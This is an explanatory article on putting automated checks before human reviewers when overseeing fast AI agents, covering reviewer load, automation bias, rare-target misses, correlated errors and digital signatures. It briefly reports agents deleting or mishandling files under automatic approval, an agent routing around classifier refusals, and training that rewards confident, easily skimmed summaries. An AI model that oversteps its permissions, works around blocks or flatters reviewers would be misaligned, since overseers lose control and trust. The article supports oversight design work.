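# When automated checks should come before human judgment in overseeing fast AI systems

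## What it means to put an automated check before a human

In machine-first oversight, software examines what an automated system has done, or is about to do, before any person looks at it. Email providers have long filtered spam this way, and banks screen card payments the same way. More recently, makers of AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as by running commands and editing files) have adopted it because agents act faster than people can read. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can step in. An automated check that runs first determines how much that person has left to evaluate.

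The pipeline is simple. An event arrives, which may be an agent's request to delete a folder, a security alert, an email or a change to some code. A check runs on it. Depending on the result, the event goes through, stops, or joins a queue, and a person works through the queue and decides. A check with this power over where events go is a filter, and it can do three things:

- **Clearing** lets an event through with no human look. An airport gate that matches a traveller's face to a passport and opens without an officer clears the traveller.
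- **Blocking** stops an event with no human look, as when a bank's software declines a card payment at the till.
- **Sorting** only changes the order in which people see events. An inbox that lifts important messages to the top still leaves every message there to read.

Mistakes come to light differently in each case. A wrongly declined customer complains, while a harmful event that a filter clears may go unnoticed until the damage is visible. Sorting seems the least drastic option as long as the reviewer can get through the whole queue.

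*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate" in which deny rules block dangerous actions, allow rules clear low-risk ones, and a person reviews the rest. The designer bases the rules on whether someone could undo the action and how much damage it would do if it were a mistake. Some checks are deterministic, such as verifying a digital signature. They apply a fixed rule and always give the same answer for the same input. Others are model-based, meaning that a trained AI model judges the event and can flag a harmless one or miss a harmful one.

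### Who looks first

There are alternatives to putting the automated check first. In a human-first arrangement, the person records a judgment before seeing the machine's verdict, and the software then serves as a second opinion. The person and the machine can also judge separately, with neither given the other's answer, but someone then has to settle the disagreements. Both designs keep the human judgment independent, but they require a person to review every event.

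An automated check can also run with no human behind it. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, comes close to this in its "auto mode". According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a model-based classifier allows or blocks the riskier actions. When it blocks one, the agent receives a refusal and tries another approach. A person steps in only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

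The EDPS argues that even when a human has the final say, a decision is in effect automated if that person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this condition. Its example is a risk-scoring tool that the police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the score.

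### Why speed forces a choice

Suppose an organization runs 100 agents and each takes 60 actions an hour. That makes 6,000 events an hour. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each gets through 120. In general,

reviewers needed = events per hour × seconds per event ÷ 3,600

which here gives 6,000 × 30 ÷ 3,600 = 50 people, working without a pause. That is one reviewer for every two agents, and the number doubles if the agents do.

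Thirty seconds is also an optimistic estimate of how long a review takes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that reading every changed branch of a program, working out what it should do and running the tests takes far more work than clicking "approve". At five minutes per event, the same workload takes 500 people.

An organization that will not hire enough reviewers has to slow the agents down, spend less time on each event, or let some events pass unreviewed, in which case something has to choose which ones. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) recommends adding delay, pausing low-priority agents, or bringing in more people when load exceeds a set budget per reviewer. Sorting events by risk does not avoid this choice. If three reviewers receive 6,000 events an hour in order of risk, 5,640 go unread each hour, and unless those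 events wait, the sorting has in effect cleared them.

The sum also assumes that the hundredth look is as good as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, compares a guard that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the second may be less safe, because the reviewer is clicking by reflex when the dangerous action finally comes. Turan put the idea into a simulation in which the chance that a reviewer judges correctly after ℓ reviews is

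r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer is perfectly accurate for the first C events, then loses two percentage points of accuracy with each further event, down to a floor of 20%. With C set at 25, accuracy reaches that floor at the 65th review, a little over half an hour into the shift if each review takes 30 seconds. On a set of 125 deliberately difficult agent actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the guard sent every action to the reviewer, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of the actions.

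Turan invented the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to real people, so the simulation cannot establish that human reviewers behave this way. It shows that if attention falls with load at anything like this rate, reviewing everything is less cautious than it appears.

### Counting a check's errors

Take the same 6,000 events and suppose, for illustration, that 60 are harmful. A filter flags some for review and clears the rest.

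| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Flagged for a person** | 54 | 297 |
| **Cleared** | 6 | 5,643 |

Recall is the share of harmful events that the check catches, here 54 of 60, or 90%. The miss rate is the remaining 10%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that the check flags, here 297 of 5,940, or 5%. Prevalence is the share of events the reviewer sees that are harmful. It is 1% without the check and about 15% (54 of 351) in the flagged queue.

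The filter has cut the number of reviewers needed from fifty to three. It has also let six harmful events through without human review, and the three reviewers cannot catch those however well they work. Most of the alarms they do review are false, even though the false-alarm rate is low. The filter flags only 5% of harmless events, but there are so many of them that they outnumber the harmful events in the queue by more than five to one. Security teams that investigate alerts will recognize this ratio.

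A stricter threshold catches more harmful events but also flags more harmless ones. Where to set it depends on how bad it is to miss a harmful event compared with having a person review a harmless one.

The table also depends on knowing which events are harmful, which is often a matter of opinion for agent actions. When Turan had a language model label the 125 actions as three different reviewers, agreement was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one 45. The reviewers were simulated, and agreement among real people could be higher or lower. Still, a recall figure for this kind of judgment depends partly on whose labels the tester used.

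### What automation does to the person who remains

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of the human role in automated systems, describes chemical plants, power stations and flight decks where designers had automated normal operation and left an operator to take over when something went wrong. Designers see the operator as unreliable and try to remove him, but they still leave him the tasks they can't work out how to automate.

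The tasks left to the operator are hard. Manual skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent months watching a screen may be a beginner again when he takes over. He will probably have to do so in abnormal conditions, which demand more skill than usual. His knowledge of the process suffers too, because people recall what they use often and need practice and feedback to learn it properly. He also lacks the up-to-date mental picture of the plant that a manual controller has. Controllers used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one.

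Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm fails. Operators also cannot check the computer's decisions in real time, because it works faster and weighs more factors than they can. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, even though the designers brought in the computer because human judgment was not good enough for those decisions.

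Bainbridge still wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds, whatever the expense. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. By her argument, speed alone can be reason enough for the machine to act first, but it doesn't determine what happens to the person behind it.

A person who reviews work after an automated check can fall into automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to miss what the machine did not flag (errors of omission) and to accept its wrong advice (errors of commission). *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experimental literature, found this bias in beginners and experts, in individuals and in teams, and concluded that training or instructions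 cannot prevent it. The review also found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the automated one competes with the others for their attention. A developer who supervises an agent while doing other work is in much the same situation.

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many requests to approve actions that are nearly always harmless. The term comes from security, and the effect is related to the vigilance problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, the actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

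Reviewers of agent-written code drift in a similar direction. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that, among reviewers whose approval rate had changed by at least five percentage points, 65% had moved towards approving more. Some of that could be earned trust in better agents, but the effort reviewers put into comments pointed more towards habit.

Deskilling means losing the ability to judge cases without the machine, or never developing it. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

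### Two positions on the human check

Many developers of AI agents now think that asking a person to approve every action no longer works as a safeguard. Their best evidence is that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which also reports that the automated classifier matched or beat manual review on every measure Anthropic tested. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued to US standards officials that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Reid and colleagues, who wrote for the Australian government and do not sell agents, favour much the same division of labour.

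Anthropic's claim is narrow because the company compares its classifier with how people actually respond to approval prompts. It concedes that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and it still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, start from the same tired reviewer but draw a different lesson. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person supervising an agent has to pursue a goal, grant permissions, check accuracy and foresee consequences all at once, using material that is too long and arrives too fast to follow. The person falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will follow its plan. With less practice at judging, the person also loses the skill to do it.

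AI systems add a feedback loop that the industrial plants Bainbridge described did not have. Developers often train these systems on human feedback and evaluate deployed agents by whether users approve. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which further weakens the next reviewer's scrutiny.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorize while a plan is already running. That distinction is sound, but the evidence they offer with it is weaker, consisting of self-reports and a brain-recording study of people writing essays with a language model. They also respond to the objection that better tools and explanations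 will solve the problem, saying that reading an explanation takes the same depleted attention and that no interface cures the fatigue of a long session. Passi and Singh (2026) make a related argument in *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, approval prompts and pause buttons work only when users can recognize a mistake and intervene before its consequences cascade.

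Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated pre-checks for "properties that do not require judgement", as a way to save expert attention. The worry that a filter can weaken the human check behind it extends their argument and draws on Bainbridge's point that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. A reviewer who sees only the cases the filter passes on gets less practice with ordinary ones, and knows that the cases have already been checked automatically. But the filter also spares that reviewer hundreds of pointless prompts. Which effect is larger is an empirical question that the position paper, which reports no experiment of its own, does not answer.

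Both camps would let software verify a signature and would have a person check before an agent changes a live production system. They disagree about the many events in between that require judgment but arrive too fast for a person to judge. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier had detected the danger, such as a deletion, but was wrong about whether the user's earlier words gave permission.

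## How a filter changes the number and mix of cases a reviewer sees

A filter changes how many events a reviewer reads and what share of them are harmful. Most of the effect on how much harm the filter and reviewer catch together can be calculated by simple multiplication. But one of the numbers multiplied is the reviewer's accuracy, which varies with the mix of cases, so the filter's error rates alone are not enough to calculate the result.

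### How much harm the pair catches

Suppose N events arrive and a share p of them is harmful. The filter has recall r and false-alarm rate f, and it clears everything it does not flag. A person reads every flagged event and recognizes a share h of the harmful ones. Then:

events flagged = N × [p × r + (1 − p) × f]

harms caught = N × p × r × h

The rates r and h multiply because the pair stops a harmful event only if the filter flags it and the reviewer then recognizes it.

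If 10 of 10,000 events are harmful, a filter that flags 95% of harmful events (r = 0.95) and 1% of harmless ones (f = 0.01) will flag, on average, 9.5 harmful events and about 100 harmless ones, or about 109 in all. A reviewer who recognizes 80% of the harmful events they see (h = 0.8) will catch 7.6 of the 9.5 on average. The table compares this with two ways of working without a filter.

| Arrangement | Events read | Harmful events among them | Harms caught |
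|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A careful team reads everything | 10,000 | 10 | 8 |
| A team reads what the filter flags | 109 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| A team reads 200 events at random | 200 | 0.2 | 0.16 |

Reading every event catches slightly more than reading only the flagged queue, but at 30 seconds an event it takes 83 hours instead of 55 minutes. A team that picks events at random would have to read 9,500 to catch as much as reading the flagged queue does.

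Even a poor filter helps a team that is short of time. If the filter flagged only one harmful event in ten, with the same false-alarm rate, the team would have about 101 events to read and would catch 0.8 harms on average. That is a bad result, but it is five times as many as the team would catch by reading 200 events at random.

Against a team that really can read everything, the filter wins only if

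r × (detection on flagged events) > (detection on the whole stream)

In the example, reviewers would have to recognize more than 84% of the harmful events in the flagged queue, compared with 80% in the full stream, for filtering to catch more harms overall. If a reviewer judges each event equally well in both settings, the harms caught with the filter are a subset of those the same reviewer would have caught by reading everything, so even a filter that selects well can only match full review at best. To do better, the reviewer has to judge the flagged events more accurately than they would have judged the same events in the full stream, because they have more time, are less tired or expect to find something.

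The filter's advantage therefore comes from freeing much of the reviewers' capacity and attention. Reviewers could spend ten minutes on each of the 109 flagged events and still use less than a quarter of the time they would need to look at every event for 30 seconds.

People who read everything and catch 97% of harms will still catch more than any team that sees only what a filter with 95% recall flags. A committee that decides a few grave cases a week may be able to review every case that carefully, but the team overseeing 100 coding agents cannot. The formula also treats all harms alike, so it overstates the value of a filter whose few misses are the most damaging events.

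### Clearing and blocking push prevalence in opposite directions

The flagged queue is much richer in harmful events than the original stream, and whatever the filter leaves behind is much poorer. Odds, meaning the ratio of harmful to harmless events, make the change easy to calculate:

odds among flagged events = p/(1 − p) × r/f

odds among the remaining events = p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/(1 − f)

In the example, the filter raises the odds among flagged events to 95 times their original value and lowers the odds among the remaining events to about a twentieth.

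If the filter clears the unflagged events and a person reads the flagged ones, about one in 12 of the events that person reads is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 before filtering. If the filter instead blocks the flagged events and a person reads the rest, that person reads 9,891 events, with an average of half a harmful event among them, or about one in 20,000. Harmful events are about 1,700 times more common in the first reviewer's queue than in the second's, even though the software and its error rates are the same.

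Sorting gives a single reviewer both experiences, because harmful events are common at the front of the queue and almost absent from the rest. Systems that both block and clear events fall somewhere in between. If deny rules had already stopped six harmful and five harmless events in the flagged queue, for example, the reviewer would find one harmful event in 28 instead of one in 12.

When the filter blocks, the total is different too, because the filter's own catches no longer depend on the reviewer:

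harms stopped = N × p × [r + (1 − r) × (detection on remaining events)]

The filter stops 9.5 harmful events by itself, and the reviewer can stop at most 0.5 more by reading the other 9,891 events. Blocking stops more harm here than clearing does, but it also stops about 100 harmless events.

Reviewers matter more when the blocking filter is weaker. Suppose the filter stops only half of the harmful events, and reviewers who read the unfiltered stream would have caught 80%. Adding the filter reduces the total share caught if reviewers catch less than (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 60%, of the remaining harmful events. Whether their detection rate could drop that far depends on how people respond when harmful events become rarer.

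### Rare harms are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a classic experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), volunteers searched images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners view. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) replicated the finding that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. Observers looked for a tool among toys, clothes, birds and food. They missed 10% of the tools when half the images contained one, 19% when 10% did, and 31% when 2% did.

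Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Half of them showed cancer, but the service read so many other scans that cancer prevalence stayed at about 1%. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the added cases. When six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where prevalence was 50%, they missed 12%.

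The comparison does not isolate the effect of prevalence, because the laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways and the readers knew they were in a study. Evans and her co-authors argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. They also acknowledge that earlier laboratory work by Gur and colleagues found no effect of prevalence on radiologists' overall ability to tell diseased from healthy cases. That work did not rule out a change in the balance between misses and false alarms.

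Detection seems to depend on how often each kind of target appears, as well as how often any target appears. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used data from millions of searches in a game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers could therefore still be bad at catching an unusual attack in a queue where one event in 12 is harmful. If nearly all the harmful events are careless file deletions, reviewers learn to look for those.

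#### Security tasks

Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, tested 24 people on a simulated network-defence task. For 40 minutes they watched a scrolling list of internet addresses and pressed a key whenever a new entry matched one already on the screen. They detected 83% of matches when 20% of updates contained one, and 72% when 5% did. Speed had a larger effect, with detection falling from 89% at eight updates a minute to 66% at sixteen.

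Rarity did its damage mainly at the faster pace:

| | Matches in 20% of updates | Matches in 5% of updates |
|---|---:|---:|
| **8 updates a minute** | 89% | 89% |
| **16 updates a minute** | 77% | 56% |

With six people in each group, this interaction narrowly missed statistical significance. If it is real, a clearing filter helps by giving the reviewer fewer events and by raising the share that are harmful. A blocking filter leaves nearly as many events to read but removes most of the harmful ones. Sawyer and colleagues point out that real attacks are probably much rarer than 5% of events, so the experiment may understate the problem.

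In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), participants worked through 300 emails in a simulated clerical job involving sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails. They were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and participants' accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer. Sawyer and Hancock call the implication a "prevalence paradox", in which a person becomes more likely to miss the remaining attacks as automation removes more of them. An attacker might exploit this by keeping attacks rare.

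The email result is less certain than the visual-search results. At the 1% rate, each participant saw only three attacks, so any one person's miss rate is very rough. Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to replicate the effect with real emails and a larger set of messages, but found no significant difference in misses across attack rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%. The study was a master's thesis that did not account for participants' fluency in English, and a null result with so few targets does not show that the effect is absent. It does mean we can't assume that the percentages from image search apply to reading messages, let alone to reading an agent's commands.

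### Failing to see harm, or needing more evidence to report it

A reviewer can miss more harm because they have become worse at telling harmful events from harmless ones, or because they want stronger evidence before they say "harmful". Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for yes-or-no judgments under uncertainty, separates the two:

sensitivity: d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

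threshold: c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Both rates here are the person's, not the filter's, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones, and a higher c means they say "harmful" less readily.

When tools appeared in half the images, Fleck and Mitroff's observers detected an average of 90% of the tools and raised false alarms on 0.70% of the images without tools. When tools appeared in 2% of images, they detected 69% and raised false alarms on 0.06%. These averages give a sensitivity, or ability to tell tools from other objects, of 3.7 in both conditions. The threshold for reporting a tool rose from 0.6 to 1.4, so observers missed about three times the share of tools when tools were rare.

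This is the usual pattern in visual search. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the threshold for reporting a target rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The direction of the shift is hard to doubt, but its size is probably overestimated, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with enough data to include.

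A higher threshold can be perfectly sensible. To keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible, a reviewer should call an event harmful when

(how much better harm explains the evidence) > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a reviewer of the raw stream should report an event only when the evidence favours harm by about ten to one. After blocking, that threshold should be nearly 200 to one. In the flagged queue, it should be about one to ten, so even an event that looks fairly innocent deserves a report. The higher miss rate is a fault only when the reviewer gives misses too little weight or misjudges how common harm is. Evans and colleagues make a similar point about cancer screening, where reluctance to conclude that something rare is present, though useful in most of life, may do too much harm.

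The share of harmful cases also affects how thoroughly a reviewer should check each one. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked financial summaries that another AI had drafted. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worth doing only if more than 4.5% of drafts (27/600) contained an error. The model did check more when its instructions gave a higher error rate, though not in exactly the pattern that the paper's theory predicts. With the same time values, a full check would not be worthwhile in a stream with one harmful event in 1,000, but it would be in a queue with one in 12.

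#### What moves the threshold

If reviewers miss harm because their threshold for flagging work is too high, an organization can try to lower it, but this produces more false alarms, sometimes many more. In a calculated example from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), reviewers detect 21.5% of errors when they raise false alarms on 5% of sound work. With the same skill, they detect 50.6% if they accept false alarms on 20% of sound work.

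Caruso and colleagues found larger threshold shifts in studies where participants learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to keep answering "no". In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead widen their idea of the target as it becomes rarer. Someone who approves agent actions seldom learns straight away whether an approval was right, so laboratory results with constant feedback may overstate the threshold shift for that kind of work.

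In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) had 290 people on a medical-labelling app look for cancerous blood cells, which made up 20% of the unlabelled images throughout. People also received practice images with feedback. Cancerous cells made up 20% of these images for some people and 50% for others. The 50% group missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

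They also asked some participants for a probability instead of a yes or no, and used the practice images to correct systematic bias in the answers. With mostly harmless practice images, yes-or-no votes from groups of nine missed 28% of the cancerous cells, while corrected probabilities missed about 9%, with false alarms on only about 3% of healthy cells. A formula could recover those cases only because the participants had noticed something and their estimates reflected it, though they had given it too little weight.

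Other remedies for missed rare targets have worked poorly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven, including slowing searchers' responses and having them work in pairs. Only brief periods of frequent targets with feedback, a method similar to planting test cases, raised detection, and they also raised false alarms.

#### What a threshold does not explain

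Fleck and Mitroff dispute that their observers had failed to find the tools. They let half of the observers press a key to reverse the previous answer. At the lowest prevalence, corrections cut misses from 27% to 10%, the same as at medium prevalence, and 94% of all corrections fixed a miss. People had often noticed the tool a moment after pressing "absent". However, the average response took less than three seconds, and Fleck and Mitroff doubt that hasty keystrokes explain the errors of radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Clicking through approval prompts is probably closer to the experiment's quick task than to reading a scan.

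There is some evidence that rare targets also make people worse at telling targets from non-targets. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, calls the threshold shift important, "though not the whole story". *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people look at fewer of the objects in each image when targets are rare, so they judge on less evidence. The mammography figures may also reflect a loss of discrimination. Evans and colleagues recorded false alarms on 27% of healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. Combined with the miss rates, these give sensitivities of about 1.8 and 1.4. But the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant, and the change of setting could account for some of the drop in sensitivity.

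Sarno and Neider (2021) found in *So Many Phish, So Little Time* that people can become worse at telling phishing emails from legitimate ones when phishing is rare. In all three experiments, participants did little better than chance and were overconfident. If such poor performance is typical, rarity is a secondary problem for reviewers of suspicious messages. Lowering their threshold for reporting would make them report more emails of every kind without helping them pick out the dangerous ones.

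### When most alarms are false

The filter also has a threshold, and lowering it makes the filter flag more harmful events but also more harmless ones. Suppose this raises recall in the example from 95% to 99% and the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%. The filter now flags 509 events, of which one in 51 is harmful. If reviewers still recognize 80% of the harmful events they read, the filter and reviewers together catch 7.9 harmful events instead of 7.6.

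That gain disappears if the reviewers' detection rate falls from 80% to 77%. If the team has time to read only 200 of the 509 events, it catches about 3.1 harms, less than half the number it would catch with the less sensitive filter.

A slip of that size is easy to imagine, because people who get many false alarms begin to discount warnings, get to them late or close them unread. This cry-wolf effect differs from the prevalence effect, in which a person looks at a case and fails to report the harm in it. Ignoring alarms is partly reasonable. If one alarm in 51 is real and each takes ten minutes to investigate, a team works for more than eight hours for every harmful event in the queue.

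People seem to distrust a filter's alarms more than is warranted. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* builds on Parasuraman and Riley's earlier finding that people tend to disregard an imperfect automated aid even when its advice would help them. A reviewer can also dismiss the flagged events and still assume that the unflagged ones are safe, which combines the harms of too little trust and too much.

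Sawyer and colleagues note that intrusion-detection software already flags anything that resembles a known attack, and that attackers can greatly increase the number of false positives by making malicious code look like normal traffic. Defenders then have to sort through more alarms to find the same attack.

Designers should therefore consider how many alarms people can handle when they set a filter's threshold. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) analyzes this problem in factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor alerts a human operator, who then investigates. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the alarm alone the best balance of detection and false alarms. The paper shows that this choice does not give the best performance for the alarm and operator together, and that adjusting the threshold to the operator's workload can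 bring large gains. People who test a filter without its reviewers will tend to make the same mistake.

### Two checks that miss the same events

A second check is most valuable when it catches what the first one misses. If either of two checks can stop a harmful event, and their misses are independent, then

chance that both miss = m₁ × m₂

where m₁ and m₂ are their separate miss rates. A filter that misses 5% and a person who misses 20% would together miss only 1%. Organizations that describe their safeguards as layers often have this multiplication in mind.

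Misses are seldom independent. If ρ is the correlation between them, the formula becomes

chance that both miss = m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

With the same filter and the same person:

| Correlation between misses | Harms that both miss | Share of the filter's misses that the person catches |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 3.6% | 28% |
| 0.46 (the maximum here) | 5.0% | 0% |

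A moderate correlation between the filter's misses and the reviewer's more than triples the harm that gets through. At the maximum correlation, the reviewer misses every harmful event that the filter misses, and so adds nothing despite catching 80% of harmful events overall. This adds to the difficulty of reviewing what a blocking filter leaves behind, because the remaining harmful events are very rare and are also the ones that were hard enough for the filter to miss.

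The formula does not apply when a filter clears events, because the reviewer never sees what it missed. Overlap is then less of a worry. If the reviewer would have missed the cleared harms anyway, clearing them leads to no more missed harms than having that reviewer read everything. With complete overlap, the filtered queue in the 10,000-event example yields 8 harms instead of 7.6, the same as the careful team that reads the whole stream. Overlap does undermine later human review of a sample of cleared events, since the reviewer would tend to miss the same harms as the filter.

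Shared evidence is one source of correlation. In Sorkin and Woods's model, the operator and the alarm monitor "partially correlated noisy channels", so a misleading reading can cause both to err. A reviewer who judges an agent's action from a classifier's summary is an extreme case, because they cannot see anything the summary leaves out.

Some cases are also harder for everyone. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports an experiment in which people saw the same displays twice. In one set of displays, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance. In another set, double misses were no more common than expected by chance. In the mammography study, however, at least one of the six radiologists who read the cases again in the laboratory found each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and all six found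 seven of them. Those cancers were visible, and a second look under different conditions had a good chance of catching them.

A shared bias can defeat even a large group. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students classified blood cells and only 10% of the images showed cancer. Individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. When the researchers took majority votes from groups of up to seven, larger groups missed more. If each person is right with probability a, and three people vote independently, the majority is right with probability

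a³ + 3a²(1 − a)

which is less than a whenever a is below one half. Rarity had pushed the average student just below that line, so voting amplified the error.

If one "yes" among seven had been enough to flag a cell, and the students' errors had been independent, the group would have missed less than 1% of the cancerous cells, though it would have raised many more false alarms. But people who all expect harm to be rare do not make independent errors, so adding more of them gives less protection than it would if their errors were independent. A second reviewer who sees a different mix of cases, or who opens the changed files instead of reading the same summary, is likely to help more than a third or fourth who works the same way as the first.

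## What signatures and provenance records can and cannot settle

Checking a digital signature gives an overseer evidence that nobody can get by reading an event, so the check and a human reviewer should rarely make the same mistakes. The check is also fast and deterministic, which makes it a good fit for the front of the pipeline. But it establishes only whose key signed something and whether anyone has changed it since.

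### How a signature works

A signer holds two linked keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification, and CISA's *Understanding Digital Signatures*, a plain-language guide from the US cybersecurity agency, describe essentially the same procedure:

1. The signer's software runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, called a digest. Changing any part of the file gives a completely different digest.
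2. The software combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature, and sends it along with the file.
3. The recipient's software computes its own digest of the file that arrived.
4. It then uses the public key to test whether the signature matches that digest. If someone has altered the file, the test fails.

A stripped-down version of RSA, one of the three methods NIST approves, shows why only the key's holder can sign. Let the public key be the numbers 3 and 55, the private key 27, and the digest 8. The signature is

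8²⁷ mod 55 = 2

where "mod 55" means the remainder after dividing by 55. To verify it, the recipient raises the signature to the power 3:

2³ mod 55 = 8

That matches the digest, so the signature is valid. If someone changes the file and its digest becomes 9, the old signature still gives 8 and the check fails. Signing the new digest requires the private key, and finding it from the public key means factoring 55 into primes. This is easy for 55, but real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, and no one is known to have factored one.

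A person cannot check signatures or provenance records by eye. Two copies of a program that differ in one hidden instruction can look identical, and visible details such as a sender's name or a logo are easy to copy. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, sent simulated phishing emails to 12,511 employees of a financial technology firm. The click rate was 7% for the easiest emails to spot and 15% for the hardest, and training made no significant difference. A signature check gives the same result however convincing the email looks, and a person's opinion cannot change that result, so there is little point in asking a person to look first.

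The recipient also needs to know who owns the public key. Usually a certificate authority, a trusted third party, checks the owner's identity and signs a certificate that links the key to a name. The recipient can attribute a signature to that owner only if the private key has stayed private. A valid signature therefore shows only that someone able to use the private key signed exactly these bytes. The owner may not have known what the bytes contained, or someone else may have used the key.

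### What a pass proves in four settings

#### Email

With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs the body of a message and some of its headers, and the receiving server checks the signature using a public key from the sending domain's public records. DMARC, a companion standard, requires the domain that passed authentication to match the one in the "From" line that the reader sees. It also lets a domain's owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails. An unsigned message can still pass DMARC if it comes from a server on the domain's published list.

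If an email passes authentication, the domain in its "From" line authorized the message, and a DKIM pass also proves that the signed parts arrived unaltered. Neither result makes the domain trustworthy. A fraudster can send correctly signed mail by registering a look-alike domain or breaking into an employee's mailbox.

Email authentication is common among large senders. Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to use both DKIM and DMARC since February 2024. But they accept a DMARC setting with which the sender requests no action on mail that fails the check, so a DMARC record does not guarantee that receivers will reject forged mail.

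#### Software builds

A build attestation is a signed record of how a piece of software was built, including the source code used and the system that built it. Three projects supply most of the standards and tools. The in-toto project defines a format for attestations and procedures for checking them. Sigstore issues short-lived signing certificates tied to an account or an automated job, so developers have no long-lived signing key to lose. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well the build system protects the record.

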